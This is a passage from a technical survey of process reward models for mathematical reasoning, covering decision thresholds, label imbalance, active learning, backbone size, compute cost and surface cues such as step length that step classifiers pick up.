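The usual threshold is 0.5, but two classifiers from the company Skywork give a numerical score instead of labelling steps correct or incorrect, so Zheng and colleagues needed another rule to test them on ProcessBench. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the GSM8K part of the benchmark and used it on all four parts. This makes the GSM8K result slightly too favourable, since the threshold was fitted to the same solutions. It may also lower the classifiers' F1 on harder problems. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench, so a threshold that gives few false alarms on GSM8K gives more per solution on OlympiadBench. The F1 of Skywork's 7-billion-parameter classifier was 70.8 on GSM8K and 22.9 on OlympiadBench.

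*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) follows the same procedure, but for each model it selects both the threshold and the way to turn scores into verdicts, such as using the change in score from one step to the next. Each extra choice makes it easier to fit the GSM8K solutions.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) sets one threshold per model, the one with the best overall F1 on the validation data of a benchmark of reasoning about images. Its model predicts a mean score μ and a number κ that is larger when the estimate is more certain. From these it computes a standard deviation σ and lowers the score of uncertain steps:

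$$s=\mu-0.5\,\sigma,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

A step with a mean of 0.7 scores 0.59 if κ is 3 and 0.65 if κ is 20, so a threshold of 0.6 would flag only the step with a κ of 3.

Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones. It leaned slightly towards positive labels, so they counted a step as wrong whenever the PRM assigned it more than a 20% probability of being negative. By the class-weight formula, this has the same effect as giving wrong steps a weight of 4 and keeping the threshold at 0.5. They call the 20% threshold arbitrary and report no comparison with other values.

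The best threshold also depends on the metric. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen's PRM800K classifier located the error in 29.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions and passed 86.1% of the correct ones. At these rates, gaining one point on faulty solutions raises F1 by 1.1 points, while losing one on correct solutions lowers it by only 0.13. A stricter threshold would therefore probably raise F1, as long as it didn't flag too many steps before the true error. The same change would hurt a developer whose policy is usually right, because most of the policy's solutions are correct and more of them would be wrongly flagged.

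Some classifiers lean towards rejecting steps. In *Socratic-PRMBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested PRMs on 2,995 solutions into which a language model had inserted errors. Qwen's later 7-billion-parameter classifier accepted 90.8% of the correct steps and rejected 42.9% of the wrong ones, while Skywork's accepted 22.7% and rejected 93.0%. A threshold that doesn't suit Skywork's scores would produce this result, so the test may be a poor measure of how well the classifier ranks steps. The benchmark also counts some redundant steps as errors, whereas classifiers that treat neutral steps as correct learn to accept many of them.

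### The case that the bias does harm

Agrawal and colleagues make the fullest argument that skewed data harms step classifiers by training them to accept whatever looks plausible. Their main evidence comes from *PRMBench* (2025), a set of 6,216 samples with 83,456 step labels, built with language models and human filtering. The last column of the table below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of accepted steps that would be correct if half of all candidate steps were wrong.

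| Model | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Accepted steps that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B, a PRM | 95.5 | 78.8 | 55 |
| Qwen's 7B classifier | 95.4 | 69.3 | 58 |
| ThinkPRM-7B, writes a critique | 83.3 | 49.1 | 63 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9 | 41.8 | 66 |
| GenPRM-7B, writes a critique and code | 52.3 | 26.1 | 67 |
| Qwen's classifier after their retraining | 87.3 | 47.1 | 65 |

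The false-accept rates depend heavily on the benchmark. PRMBench creates errors by altering correct steps, while ProcessBench contains errors that policies made on their own. Qwen's classifier located the first error in 71.0% of the faulty GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, so it accepted at most 29% of those first errors, compared with 69.3% of the errors in PRMBench.

The ceiling that Agrawal and colleagues derive for best-of-N assumes that there are no false alarms. When a share β of right solutions also fails, their equations give a limit of

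$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}$$

where *p* is again the share of right solutions and α the share of wrong solutions that pass. With *p* = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the limit is 77% without false alarms and 70% with β = 0.3. False alarms are therefore harmless in the long run only if there are no false accepts, which no model in the table achieves.

They also derive their pairwise loss from the way reinforcement learning uses rewards. When training balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original policy, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each next step by an exponential function of its reward. Training therefore changes the odds of a right step against a wrong one by a factor that depends only on the gap between their scores. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a right step scored 0.85 and a wrong one scored 0.80, that factor is 1.65.

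Retraining with the pairwise loss lowered false accepts to 47.1%. The extra training pairs alone didn't produce the drop, because a control classifier trained with cross-entropy on the same 132,000 pairs still accepted 67.0% of the wrong steps. The recipe also worked on ReasonEval-7B, where false accepts fell from 78.8% to 61.7% and false alarms rose to 13.6%.

Agrawal and colleagues plotted both error rates over a range of thresholds, and the retrained classifier had the better trade-off. This is stronger evidence of better ranking than the result at a single threshold, because raising the original classifier's threshold would also reduce false accepts.

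The same control weakens their explanation. Each training pair contains one right step and one wrong one, so retraining with cross-entropy on these pairs used balanced data, yet false accepts fell by only about two points. If the skew were the main cause, they should have fallen further. However, the classifier had already finished its original training, and a short retraining may not undo what it had learned.

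The new classifier did better in downstream tests, but the tests were small. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of up to 33% in best-of-N and up to 22% when the classifier guides the search step by step, on mathematics and programming problems. The MATH test had only 100 problems. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the new rewards, its score on American competition problems (AMC) rose from 3.6% to 9.6%, but it solved none of the harder AIME problems with either reward.

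### Balancing the training data

Developers can also change the mix of training examples. For *Athena*, a PRM for problems with images and text, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that correct steps are the majority in most step-labelled datasets, including PRM800K and their own. They repeated the solutions with wrong steps during training and report better results for little extra computation.

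Repeating a faulty solution has the same effect as giving it more weight, which increases the weight of its correct steps as well as its wrong one. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 correct solutions of eight steps and 1,000 faulty ones labeled up to the first error, at step 5. Wrong steps make up 7.7% of the labels. Using each faulty solution four times raises their share to 14.3%, but repetition can never raise it above 20%, because each faulty solution adds four correct labels for every wrong one. To balance the steps, a developer must weight them individually or leave some of the correct ones out of the loss.

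### Choosing which solutions to label

When labels are expensive, a team can use active learning, which means labelling the most informative solutions instead of a random sample. Lightman and colleagues tested this with small models, using their large PRM in place of human annotators. They trained a first classifier on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. They then chose which solutions to label, taking 80% from the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers and 20% from the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong. From the slopes of the two learning curves, they estimate that this selection was 2.6 times as data-efficient as random choice.

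The result fell slightly below the trend with 200 selected solutions per problem, a fifth of the pool. The team attributes this to a lack of variety. Retraining the selecting classifier between rounds made the process unstable and brought no improvement, so these experiments don't support the repeated retraining the team used to collect PRM800K.

The selection helped even though it filled the dataset with wrong solutions, partly because wrong solutions supply more wrong steps per label and so make the step labels more balanced. If a policy gets half its solutions right, with ten steps each, and makes its first error at step 5 in the rest, where labeling stops, a random sample has 14 correct steps for each wrong one. A sample of only wrong solutions has four.

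The errors are also more useful. With cross-entropy, the gradient on a wrong step equals its score, so an error that scores 0.95, the kind this selection is meant to find, gives a correction 19 times as large as one that scores 0.05. An outcome model can't use this data as easily, because it gets only one label per solution and nearly all of those labels would be "wrong". Lightman and colleagues did not train their ORM on PRM800K's solutions alone for this reason.

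ActPRM, the many-headed classifier of Duan and colleagues, instead selects solutions to label by its own uncertainty, measured by disagreement among its heads and by low confidence. On the pool of 100,000 solutions, its ProcessBench F1 was 3.3 points higher than that of random selection when each had used half the labels. With 62.5% of the labels, it reached 68.0, slightly higher than with all of them. Using both signals worked better than using either alone.

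The team then applied the method to 1,061,763 new solutions and kept 563,030 for QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, to label, which reduced the annotation by 47%. To check that the gain came from selection and not just from the quality of the pool, they trained on 256,000 selected solutions and, separately, on 256,000 from the whole pool. The selected solutions gave consistently better ProcessBench results and a higher training loss, which suggests that they were harder.

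ActPRM reaches a final F1 of 75.0, 1.5 points above Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier. Duan and colleagues estimate that ActPRM used 6% of the annotation budget of Qwen's classifier, but they inferred the latter's budget from their own statistics because Qwen's training data isn't public. Further training Qwen's classifier on the selected data raised its F1 from 73.5 to 76.0. QwQ-32B itself scores 81.6, so the labels contain more information than either classifier learned from them. On PRMBench, ActPRM only matched Qwen's classifier, with both scoring 65.5.

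Selecting steps by uncertainty can miss confident errors. If every head gives a wrong step 0.99, ActPRM treats the step as settled and may never select it for labeling. Lightman and colleagues select solutions that score highly but reach a wrong final answer, which means at least one step's score must be mistaken. Their method works only for problems with known answers.

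## Backbone size and starting weights

A developer with a labelled dataset still has to choose how many parameters the backbone has and which weights training starts from. Published classifiers often differ in both, so comparing two of them rarely shows which choice caused a difference in performance.

### Larger backbones on the same recipe

Qwen's two released classifiers come closest to a controlled test of backbone size. Zhang and colleagues started both from the same family of mathematics-tuned models and used the same labelling method and loss. Increasing the size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised average ProcessBench F1 from 73.5 to 78.3.

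| Subset | Errors located, 7B (%) | Errors located, 72B (%) | Correct solutions passed, 7B (%) | Correct solutions passed, 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0 | 78.7 | 96.4 | 97.9 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 74.2 | 90.4 | 88.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.7 | 67.9 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 55.2 | 64.8 | 83.0 | 78.8 |

The larger classifier locates more errors on every subset, but outside GSM8K it also rejects more correct solutions. Part of its gain may therefore come from stricter scoring, which a higher threshold could reproduce in the smaller one. Size helps most with faulty solutions that still reach the right answer. Of the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter classifier located the error in 56% and the larger one in 66%.

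The gain in best-of-8 was smaller, from 67.6% to 69.3%. More than half of it came from one of the seven benchmarks, MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions on which accuracy rose from 74.5% to 81.1%. On the other six, the larger classifier led by 0.9 points on average. The gap was wider, at 3.1 points, when the classifiers picked each next step from eight candidates.

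Labels matter far more than backbone size. Classifiers with the same 7-billion-parameter backbone scored from 28.9 to 73.5 depending on their training data, a range about nine times the gain from a tenfold increase in size.

Size and label quality also interact. Xie and colleagues trained backbones of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the same 128,000 solutions with three versions of the rollout labels.

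| Labels | 1.5B, average F1 | 7B, average F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | 26.0 | 30.4 | 4.4 |
| With the reflection check | 32.4 | 44.3 | 11.9 |
| With the check and relabelling | 39.0 | 57.4 | 18.4 |

The larger backbone gains more as the labels improve. A plausible reason is that noisy labels limit what any network can learn, so the extra capacity doesn't help. The last row overstates the effect of size because each classifier relabels its own training data, and a better classifier produces better labels. The first two rows don't have this problem because both backbones trained on the same labels.

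Skywork's classifiers fit the pattern. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 42.1 on ProcessBench and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scores 36.4. Most of the difference comes from GSM8K, where they score 70.8 and 59.0. On Omni-MATH they score 21.0 and 19.2.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of sizes in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. They trained classifiers from seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and used each one to choose among solutions generated by the same policy. Accuracy rose quickly with size among the small models and more slowly after that. They measured only final-answer accuracy, which distinguishes poorly between good step classifiers, so accuracy at locating errors may level off at a larger size.

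### Solving problems and checking them

Pala and colleagues built PathFinder-PRM on a mathematics-tuned model because earlier work had found that models good at solving problems are also good at verifying solutions. They cite *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ReasonEval. Xia, Li and colleagues fine-tuned seven backbones on PRM800K's human labels and tested them on 159 solutions to MATH problems. Every solution had the right final answer, but undergraduates with a strong mathematical background had found a wrong step in 83 of them. The table gives the AUROC for whole solutions and for single steps.

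| Backbone | Starting weights | AUROC, solutions (%) | AUROC, steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | General base model | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.0 | Tuned to solve mathematics problems | 81.9 | 83.9 |
| Mistral-7B | General base model | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Llemma-7B | Pretrained further on mathematical text | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Abel-7B-002 | Tuned to solve mathematics problems | 86.2 | 90.5 |
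| WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | Tuned to solve mathematics problems | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| Llemma-34B | Pretrained further on mathematical text | 90.8 | 92.8 |

The solution scores rose with the backbone's own accuracy on MATH, except for Llemma-34B, which was the best judge but not the best solver. Xia and colleagues attribute its strength as a judge to its size and mathematical pretraining. With so few solutions, each figure in the third column has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

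A second test is more reliable because it has about 1,400 solutions to GSM8K problems. Replacing Mistral-7B with WizardMath-7B-V1.1, a tuned version of it, raised the solution-level AUROC from 79.8% to 90.7%. Llemma-34B reached 88.1%, so mathematical tuning helped more on these easy problems than having nearly five times as many parameters.

The link between a backbone's skill at mathematics and its score holds only for detecting errors. The team also used PRM800K's neutral label to train the classifiers to spot redundant steps, and on that task all seven backbones scored between 62.7% and 65.6%.

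A strong backbone also needs good labels to make a good classifier. The original Math-Shepherd classifier, built on Mistral-7B, scores 31.5 on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a newer model specialized in mathematics, on the same public dataset, and it scored 28.9. They dropped the steps after the first error, so the training sets differed slightly, but the stronger backbone clearly brought no large gain.

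Skill at solving problems also doesn't become skill at checking solutions without training. When the same team prompted two 72-billion-parameter models to critique solutions, the general Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 and the version tuned for mathematics scored 45.5. On OlympiadBench, the mathematics version located 19.5% of the errors, about half as many as the general model, while passing 97.3% of the correct solutions.

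### Extra pretraining and outcome models

Developers can also improve the starting weights. Before using any step labels, Lightman and colleagues continued pretraining all their backbones on MathMix, a collection of roughly 1.5 billion tokens. It contains problems with solutions (about 275 million tokens), free-form discussion of mathematics (880 million), synthetic data (130 million) and material on grading critiques (500 million), though these parts add up to about 1.8 billion, more than the stated total. Google trained its Minerva models on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages, which it filtered much less strictly.

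The team trained the large models on two passes through MathMix, and the small ones on six passes through a version of about a billion tokens that left out the critiques. Only the large models were therefore trained on something close to verification before they became classifiers. The team reports that MathMix improved mathematical reasoning but gives no result for a PRM trained without it, so its contribution to the 78.2% on MATH is unknown.

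Uesato and colleagues had human labels on only 1,560 solutions, too few to turn a language model into a classifier, so they started the PRM from the weights of their trained ORM. The ORM's scores already agreed well with human step labels, so the new labels only had to adjust a working verifier. Because the ORM had trained on 96 sampled solutions for each problem, the PRM's slightly lower final-answer error doesn't show what the 1,560 labelled solutions could achieve alone.

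An outcome model is easy to train wherever a program can check answers, which makes it a convenient starting point. But it has learned to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, and a small set of step labels has to correct this.

### Learning rates, epochs and overfitting

Lightman and colleagues found that low learning rates were important for stable training because classification is very different from the next-token prediction a network learns in pretraining. The published learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, are small.

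| Team | Starting weights | Labelled solutions | Peak learning rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Outcome reward model, 70B | 1,560 | 0.0000001 | Best checkpoint within 2,000 updates |
| Xia and colleagues | Seven backbones, 7B and 34B | 75,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 128,000 | 0.000003 | 1 in each training round |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 128,000 | 0.000005 | 1 in each training round |

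The backbone's weights move little during training. Xia and colleagues used the optimizer AdamW, which rescales gradients so that one update changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. One pass over 75,000 solutions in batches of 64 takes about 1,170 updates. The learning rate decayed from its peak to zero along a cosine curve, averaging about half the peak, so each weight moved by at most about 0.0006 in total.

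The number of training passes matters less. Lightman and colleagues trained every PRM for two epochs (full passes over the data). The second epoch helped while the dataset was small and added less once it had grown, and a few more epochs made no noticeable difference. Stopping too soon is also a risk, since accuracy can stay flat early in training, jump suddenly, and then climb slowly, as Chen and colleagues observed.

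A network trained on few labels is more likely to overfit, memorizing its training examples instead of learning a general rule. The number of step labels can make this risk look smaller than it is. The labels in PRM800K cover only 12,000 problems, and solutions to the same problem repeat much of the same reasoning. A developer who holds out data to monitor training should therefore hold out whole problems, not individual solutions. Lightman and colleagues added MATH test problems to the training set because they had begun to label several solutions per problem and feared overfitting to the original 7,500 training problems. They left open how many distinct problems a PRM needs.

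Uesato and colleagues trained the PRM at a twentieth of the ORM's learning rate. They measured its loss on 162 separately labelled solutions and, because that loss fluctuated during training, kept the checkpoint where it was lowest.

More training data is the better fix when it is available. When Xie and colleagues increased their training set from 16,000 to 128,000 solutions, the F1 of their 7-billion-parameter classifier rose from 57.2 to 77.9 on GSM8K and from 44.6 to 64.6 on MATH.

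Developers can also reduce the risk of memorization by freezing the backbone and training only the head, or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 115,000 weights instead of 12.8 million. Partial fine-tuning also saves memory, but it limits how far the hidden states can adapt to the new task. No published experiment seems to compare partial and full fine-tuning of a step classifier on the same labels.

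### Large models as teachers

Running a large classifier on every solution takes a lot of compute, but a team can run it once to label training data for a small one. Lightman and colleagues did this so that they could repeat experiments that would have cost too much with human labelling. Pretraining their small models took about 200 times less compute than pretraining GPT-4.

The team also used the large PRM to produce outcome labels, counting a solution as correct only if every step passed. A small ORM trained on these labels chose clearly better solutions than one trained on final-answer checks, which the team attributes to the large PRM's better labels for solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The small models learned the large PRM's mistakes, but these could not inflate the results, because the team graded the small models' choices by final answer.

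The student can also overtake its teacher, as Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier did with the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped to filter its labels.

The teacher needn't be large if its task is narrow. In the reflection check by Xie and colleagues, doubling the judge from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised agreement with human labels only from 69.3% to 70.3%.

### Scoring a policy stronger than the classifier

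Checking a solution can be easier than finding it. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned both their generator and their PRM from GPT-4. On a trigonometry problem asking for the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, the generator succeeded in 0.1% of attempts, or about two of its 1,860 solutions, and the PRM gave its top score to a correct one. The team chose this example by hand, but it shows that a classifier can recognize a correct solution that a policy of the same size almost never produces.

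The harder case is a classifier much smaller than the policy. Zhang and colleagues tested both their classifiers in best-of-8 selection on policies with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

| Selection method | 7B policy (%) | 72B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| 7B classifier | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| 72B classifier | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| Ceiling (any of the eight is right) | 74.7 | 77.5 |

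The small classifier scored below the majority vote on the large policy, and the team concludes that supervising a 72-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter PRM is difficult. The results by benchmark support a narrower conclusion. The small classifier trailed the vote on MMLU STEM, 76.4% to 84.9%, but averaged 68.8% on the other six benchmarks, one point above the vote and level with the 72-billion-parameter classifier. The large classifier also trailed the vote on MMLU STEM, at 82.3%, so classifier size can't be the only cause of the shortfall there.

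Xie and colleagues tested their classifiers on four general-purpose Qwen2.5 policies. The second column gives each policy's accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the policy writes a single answer by always taking its most probable next token.

| Policy | Greedy answer (%) | Majority vote of 8 (%) | 1.5B classifier (%) | 7B classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 59.8 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
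| 7B | 68.8 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| 14B | 72.7 | 75.8 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| 32B | 77.9 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 76.5 |

The classifiers do no worse relative to the vote as the policy grows, but their benefit over the greedy answer shrinks steadily. For the 32-billion-parameter policy the benefit is negative, so taking a single greedy answer without a classifier gives better results.

Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that small verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues. Best-of-N results can't show whether this is true, because a verifier that relies on coarse cues may still pick a right answer while missing the subtle errors of a strong policy.

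### The cost of a larger scorer

In best-of-N, the classifier reads every solution, so the compute it adds grows with both its size and N. Suppose a problem has 100 tokens and each solution has 500. For eight solutions, the policy reads the problem once and writes 4,000 tokens, while the classifier reads 4,800 tokens because it rereads the problem with each solution. If compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters, the total compute for best-of-8, as a multiple of generation alone, is as follows.

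| Policy | With a 7B classifier | With a 72B classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.2 | 13 |
| 72B | 1.1 | 2.2 |

With a larger classifier, the user's delay grows less than the amount of computation, because the classifier processes all the tokens of a solution in parallel, while the policy writes them one by one. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights. At two bytes per weight, the larger classifier takes 144 gigabytes and the smaller one 14.

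With a 7-billion-parameter policy, eight solutions scored by the large classifier take about as much compute as 48 scored by the small one. Zhang and colleagues tested three benchmarks with both 8 and 64 samples, which allows a rough comparison of the two options. The small classifier with 64 samples did better than the large one with eight on English versions of Chinese university entrance problems (75.8% against 74.3%) and on OlympiadBench (51.4% against 48.1%), but far worse on Minerva Math (33.8% against 46.0%). The Minerva Math result is suspect, because the majority vote there also fell, from 41.2% with eight samples to 34.6% with 64, which suggests that the sampling or grading differed between the two experiments.

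## Surface cues that step classifiers learn

A shortcut cue is a surface feature, such as a step's length, that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make a step correct. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that small verifiers rely on coarse cues, and larger step classifiers can do so too. Researchers test whether a classifier relies on a cue by changing the cue while leaving the reasoning alone, or by corrupting the reasoning while leaving the cue in place.

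Step classifiers can learn surface cues because the loss depends only on scores and labels, so training can't distinguish a good score based on checking the step from one based on a coincidence. Suppose 90% of the training steps are correct and half of all steps have some feature, such as a phrase that restates the goal. Of the steps with the feature, 99% are correct, compared with 81% of the others. A classifier that can't check the steps and ignores the feature minimizes its loss by scoring every step 0.90, which gives an average cross-entropy of 0.33. Using the feature to score steps 0.99 or 0.81 lowers the loss to 0.27. Checking the steps could bring the loss close to zero, but the network would have to learn to verify algebra, while pretraining has probably already taught it to represent length and phrasing.

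The classifier now mistakenly gives a score of 0.99 to wrong steps that have the feature. These steps make up only 0.5% of the training steps in this example, so the loss does little to correct their scores.

### Longer steps

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether PRMs favour long steps. They took solutions that Li and Li had collected from three policies and lengthened each step, either by repeating its text or by having a language model rewrite it in more words while keeping its meaning and any mistakes. People compared 300 rewritten passages with the originals and found that 95.3% kept the meaning. The same PRM consistently scored the longer steps higher than the originals.

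The team describes the problem with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first directly affects the second. A step's content determines both its correctness and its length, and both affect the score, although only correctness should. Another arrow stands for influences such as fluency, which the team considers minor. Length can also correlate with correctness without causing it, for example because very short steps often leave out the reasoning.

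To remove the effect of length, one would subtract the score that a step of the same length would get if its correctness played no part. Nobody can write such a step, so CoLD estimates its score with a second, much smaller model, the bias estimator. The estimator reads the step with random noise added to its tokens, which leaves the length visible but hides much of the meaning. In joint training, the loss penalizes any correlation between the classifier's score and step length, and rewards such a correlation in the estimator. The corrected score is

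$$r^* = \sigma(b)\,(r-c)-\alpha\,\ell$$

where *r* is the classifier's score, σ(*b*) is the estimator's output, ℓ is the length in tokens, and *c* and α are constants. The team found that *c* = 1.1 and α = 0.0001 worked well. Suppose a 40-token step has *r* = 0.90 and σ(*b*) = 0.3, and a padded 100-token version has *r* = 0.92 and σ(*b*) = 0.4. The corrected scores are −0.064 and −0.082, so the shorter version now ranks higher. The corrected score is no longer a probability, so a threshold of 0.5 has no meaning for it.

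The main test used a step classifier that the team trained on PRM800K. For each problem, the classifier ranked 16 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct by their lowest step score and chose the top one. GSM-Plus is a set of altered GSM8K problems.

| Version | MATH (%) | GSM-Plus (%) | Average length of chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.8 | 71.0 | 440 |
| Length penalty alone | 44.8 | 71.5 | 398 |
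| Estimator and penalty, classifier unchanged | 48.0 | 72.1 | 315 |
| Full method with joint training | 49.2 | 73.8 | 258 |

A plain length penalty barely improves accuracy. The full method gains 3.6 points on average with this policy, but only 1.1 points with each of the two weaker policies. Adding the estimator and penalty to Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter classifier raises its accuracy on MATH from 45.0% to 49.0% with the Llama policy.

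Eight of the 16 candidates were lengthened copies of the other eight, so the drop in length is partly due to the test's design. A classifier that ignored length would still pick a copy about half the time. The accuracy gain is better evidence because a copy has the same answer as its original, so accuracy can improve only if the classifier chooses a different solution. But the copies also make the candidates' lengths vary more than in ordinary use, which probably makes the bias look more harmful than it normally is.

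On ProcessBench, the corrected classifier scored 60.9 and Qwen's PRM800K classifier scored 56.5. Both use the same backbone and dataset, but Zheng and colleagues didn't report a score for their own classifier without the correction, so other training details may explain part of the difference.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that length had almost no effect on scores. They had GPT-4o reword ProcessBench solutions without changing the mathematics, then compared the scores of whole solutions. Wordier versions scored 0.01 lower on average with Qwen's released classifier and 0.03 lower with Skywork's 7-billion-parameter one. Rephrased, shortened and reordered versions changed the average score by at most 0.04.

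Both results may be right. Tiwari and colleagues used only the lowest step score for Qwen's classifier and only the last for Skywork's, so they would have missed higher scores on other steps. Scores already close to 1 also have little room to rise. The classifiers may differ in their sensitivity to length, since their training data and labels differ. For Qwen's classifier, the evidence suggests that length has a small effect on any one solution's score but can still change which of several similar solutions ranks first.

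### The final answer

Zhang and colleagues found that, for four open PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. In an eight-step solution, this would happen 12.5% of the time if every step were equally likely to score lowest. The lowest-scoring step largely determines which solution best-of-N selects, whether the step scores are combined by taking their product or their minimum. The team concludes that these models have shifted from evaluating the reasoning to evaluating the outcome. Qwen's own released classifiers gave the last step the lowest score much less often.

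Two of the four PRMs, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, are step classifiers. The other two, both called EurusPRM, are implicit PRMs, which calculate step rewards from the token probabilities of a model trained only on whole-solution labels, so a tendency to judge outcomes is less surprising in them.

A low final score can be correct. Under Math-Shepherd's prefix labels, a faulty solution should score low through to the end, and a classifier that forecasts success should give its lowest score once the wrong answer appears in its input. The 40% figure therefore partly reflects what these models were trained to predict.

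A more direct test uses the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tested nine open PRMs besides their own two released classifiers, and the best of the nine located about a third of these errors. But some of the nine miss most errors whether or not the final answer is right. To isolate the effect of a right answer, the table compares the share of errors located in all faulty solutions with the share located in those with right answers.

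| Step classifier | MATH, all faulty (%) | MATH, right answer (%) | OlympiadBench, all faulty (%) | OlympiadBench, right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen backbone, Math-Shepherd data | 18.9 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Skywork, 7B | 43.8 | 26.6 | 17.9 | 14.3 |
| Qwen backbone, PRM800K | 48.0 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen's released classifier, 7B | 68.0 | 68.1 | 55.7 | 48.4 |

On MATH, the first two classifiers do much worse when the answer is right, while the last two do equally well whether it is right or wrong. The comparison includes only 94 solutions with right answers, but Skywork's 17-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

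The right answer can't cause this gap, because a step classifier scores the faulty step before the answer appears. For the classifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data, a more likely cause is the rollout labels, which tend to mark a faulty step as correct when the policy can recover from the mistake.

### Coherence with and without the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied how much reward models use the problem itself. It tested three step classifiers (two from Skywork and one from RLHFlow) and one outcome reward model from RLHFlow by changing part of the input and measuring the change in the last step's score. Removing the question changed scores the least. Pairing the solution with another problem's question or replacing the numbers in the question changed them more. On GSM8K, replacing the numbers had the largest effect.

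They also measured how well each model could still choose solutions. The Skywork column shows best-of-16 results with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy, and the RLHFlow columns show best-of-8 results with a 1-billion-parameter general-purpose policy. All figures are averages over four benchmarks.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork classifier, 7B (%) | RLHFlow classifier (%) | RLHFlow outcome model (%) |
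|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| Question removed | 67.2 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps removed | 66.4 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Second half of the steps removed | 64.5 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Question from another problem | 64.7 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| Policy alone, no reward model | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent and rely less on understanding the problem than people assume. The table supports a weaker claim. Skywork's classifier adds only 3.0 points, and removing the question reduces that by 0.2, or about 7%. For the RLHFlow models, removing the question eliminates between a fifth and a third of the benefit. Replacing the question with one from another problem eliminates nearly all of the benefit, so the models do compare the solution with the question when they have one.

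A classifier can work without the question largely because solutions repeat most of it. The first step of the shirt solution gives the price and the discount, so a reader who never saw the problem can still check most of the later steps. But that reader can't catch a misreading of the problem. If the solution started from a price of €45 instead of €40, every calculation could be right and the answer still wrong.

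Tiwari and colleagues tested whole-solution scores for this kind of mismatch. A classifier that checks reasoning should score a solution much lower after any of these changes except the first.

| Change to the input | Qwen's classifier, 7B | Skywork's classifier, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question from another problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
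| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Qwen's classifier reacts strongly when the numbers in the question no longer match the solution. This seems to conflict with Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning, because altering the numbers leaves the solution exactly as fluent as before. When an assumption was added, Qwen's classifier lowered the score by almost 1 for many solutions and hardly at all for many others, which the average doesn't show. Skywork's classifier usually missed the assumption. The row for swapped questions is unreliable, because the paper's text describes Skywork's classifier as the one that penalizes the mismatch, while its averages show a larger drop for Qwen's classifier.

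### When a cue is useful evidence

Defenders of these classifiers can argue that a cue is often worth using. In the example with the goal-restating phrase, 55% of correct steps and 5% of wrong ones contain it, so seeing it multiplies the odds that a step is correct by 11, from 9:1 to 99:1, and a score of 0.99 is accurate. A classifier that ignored the phrase would be worse at judging steps like those in its training data.

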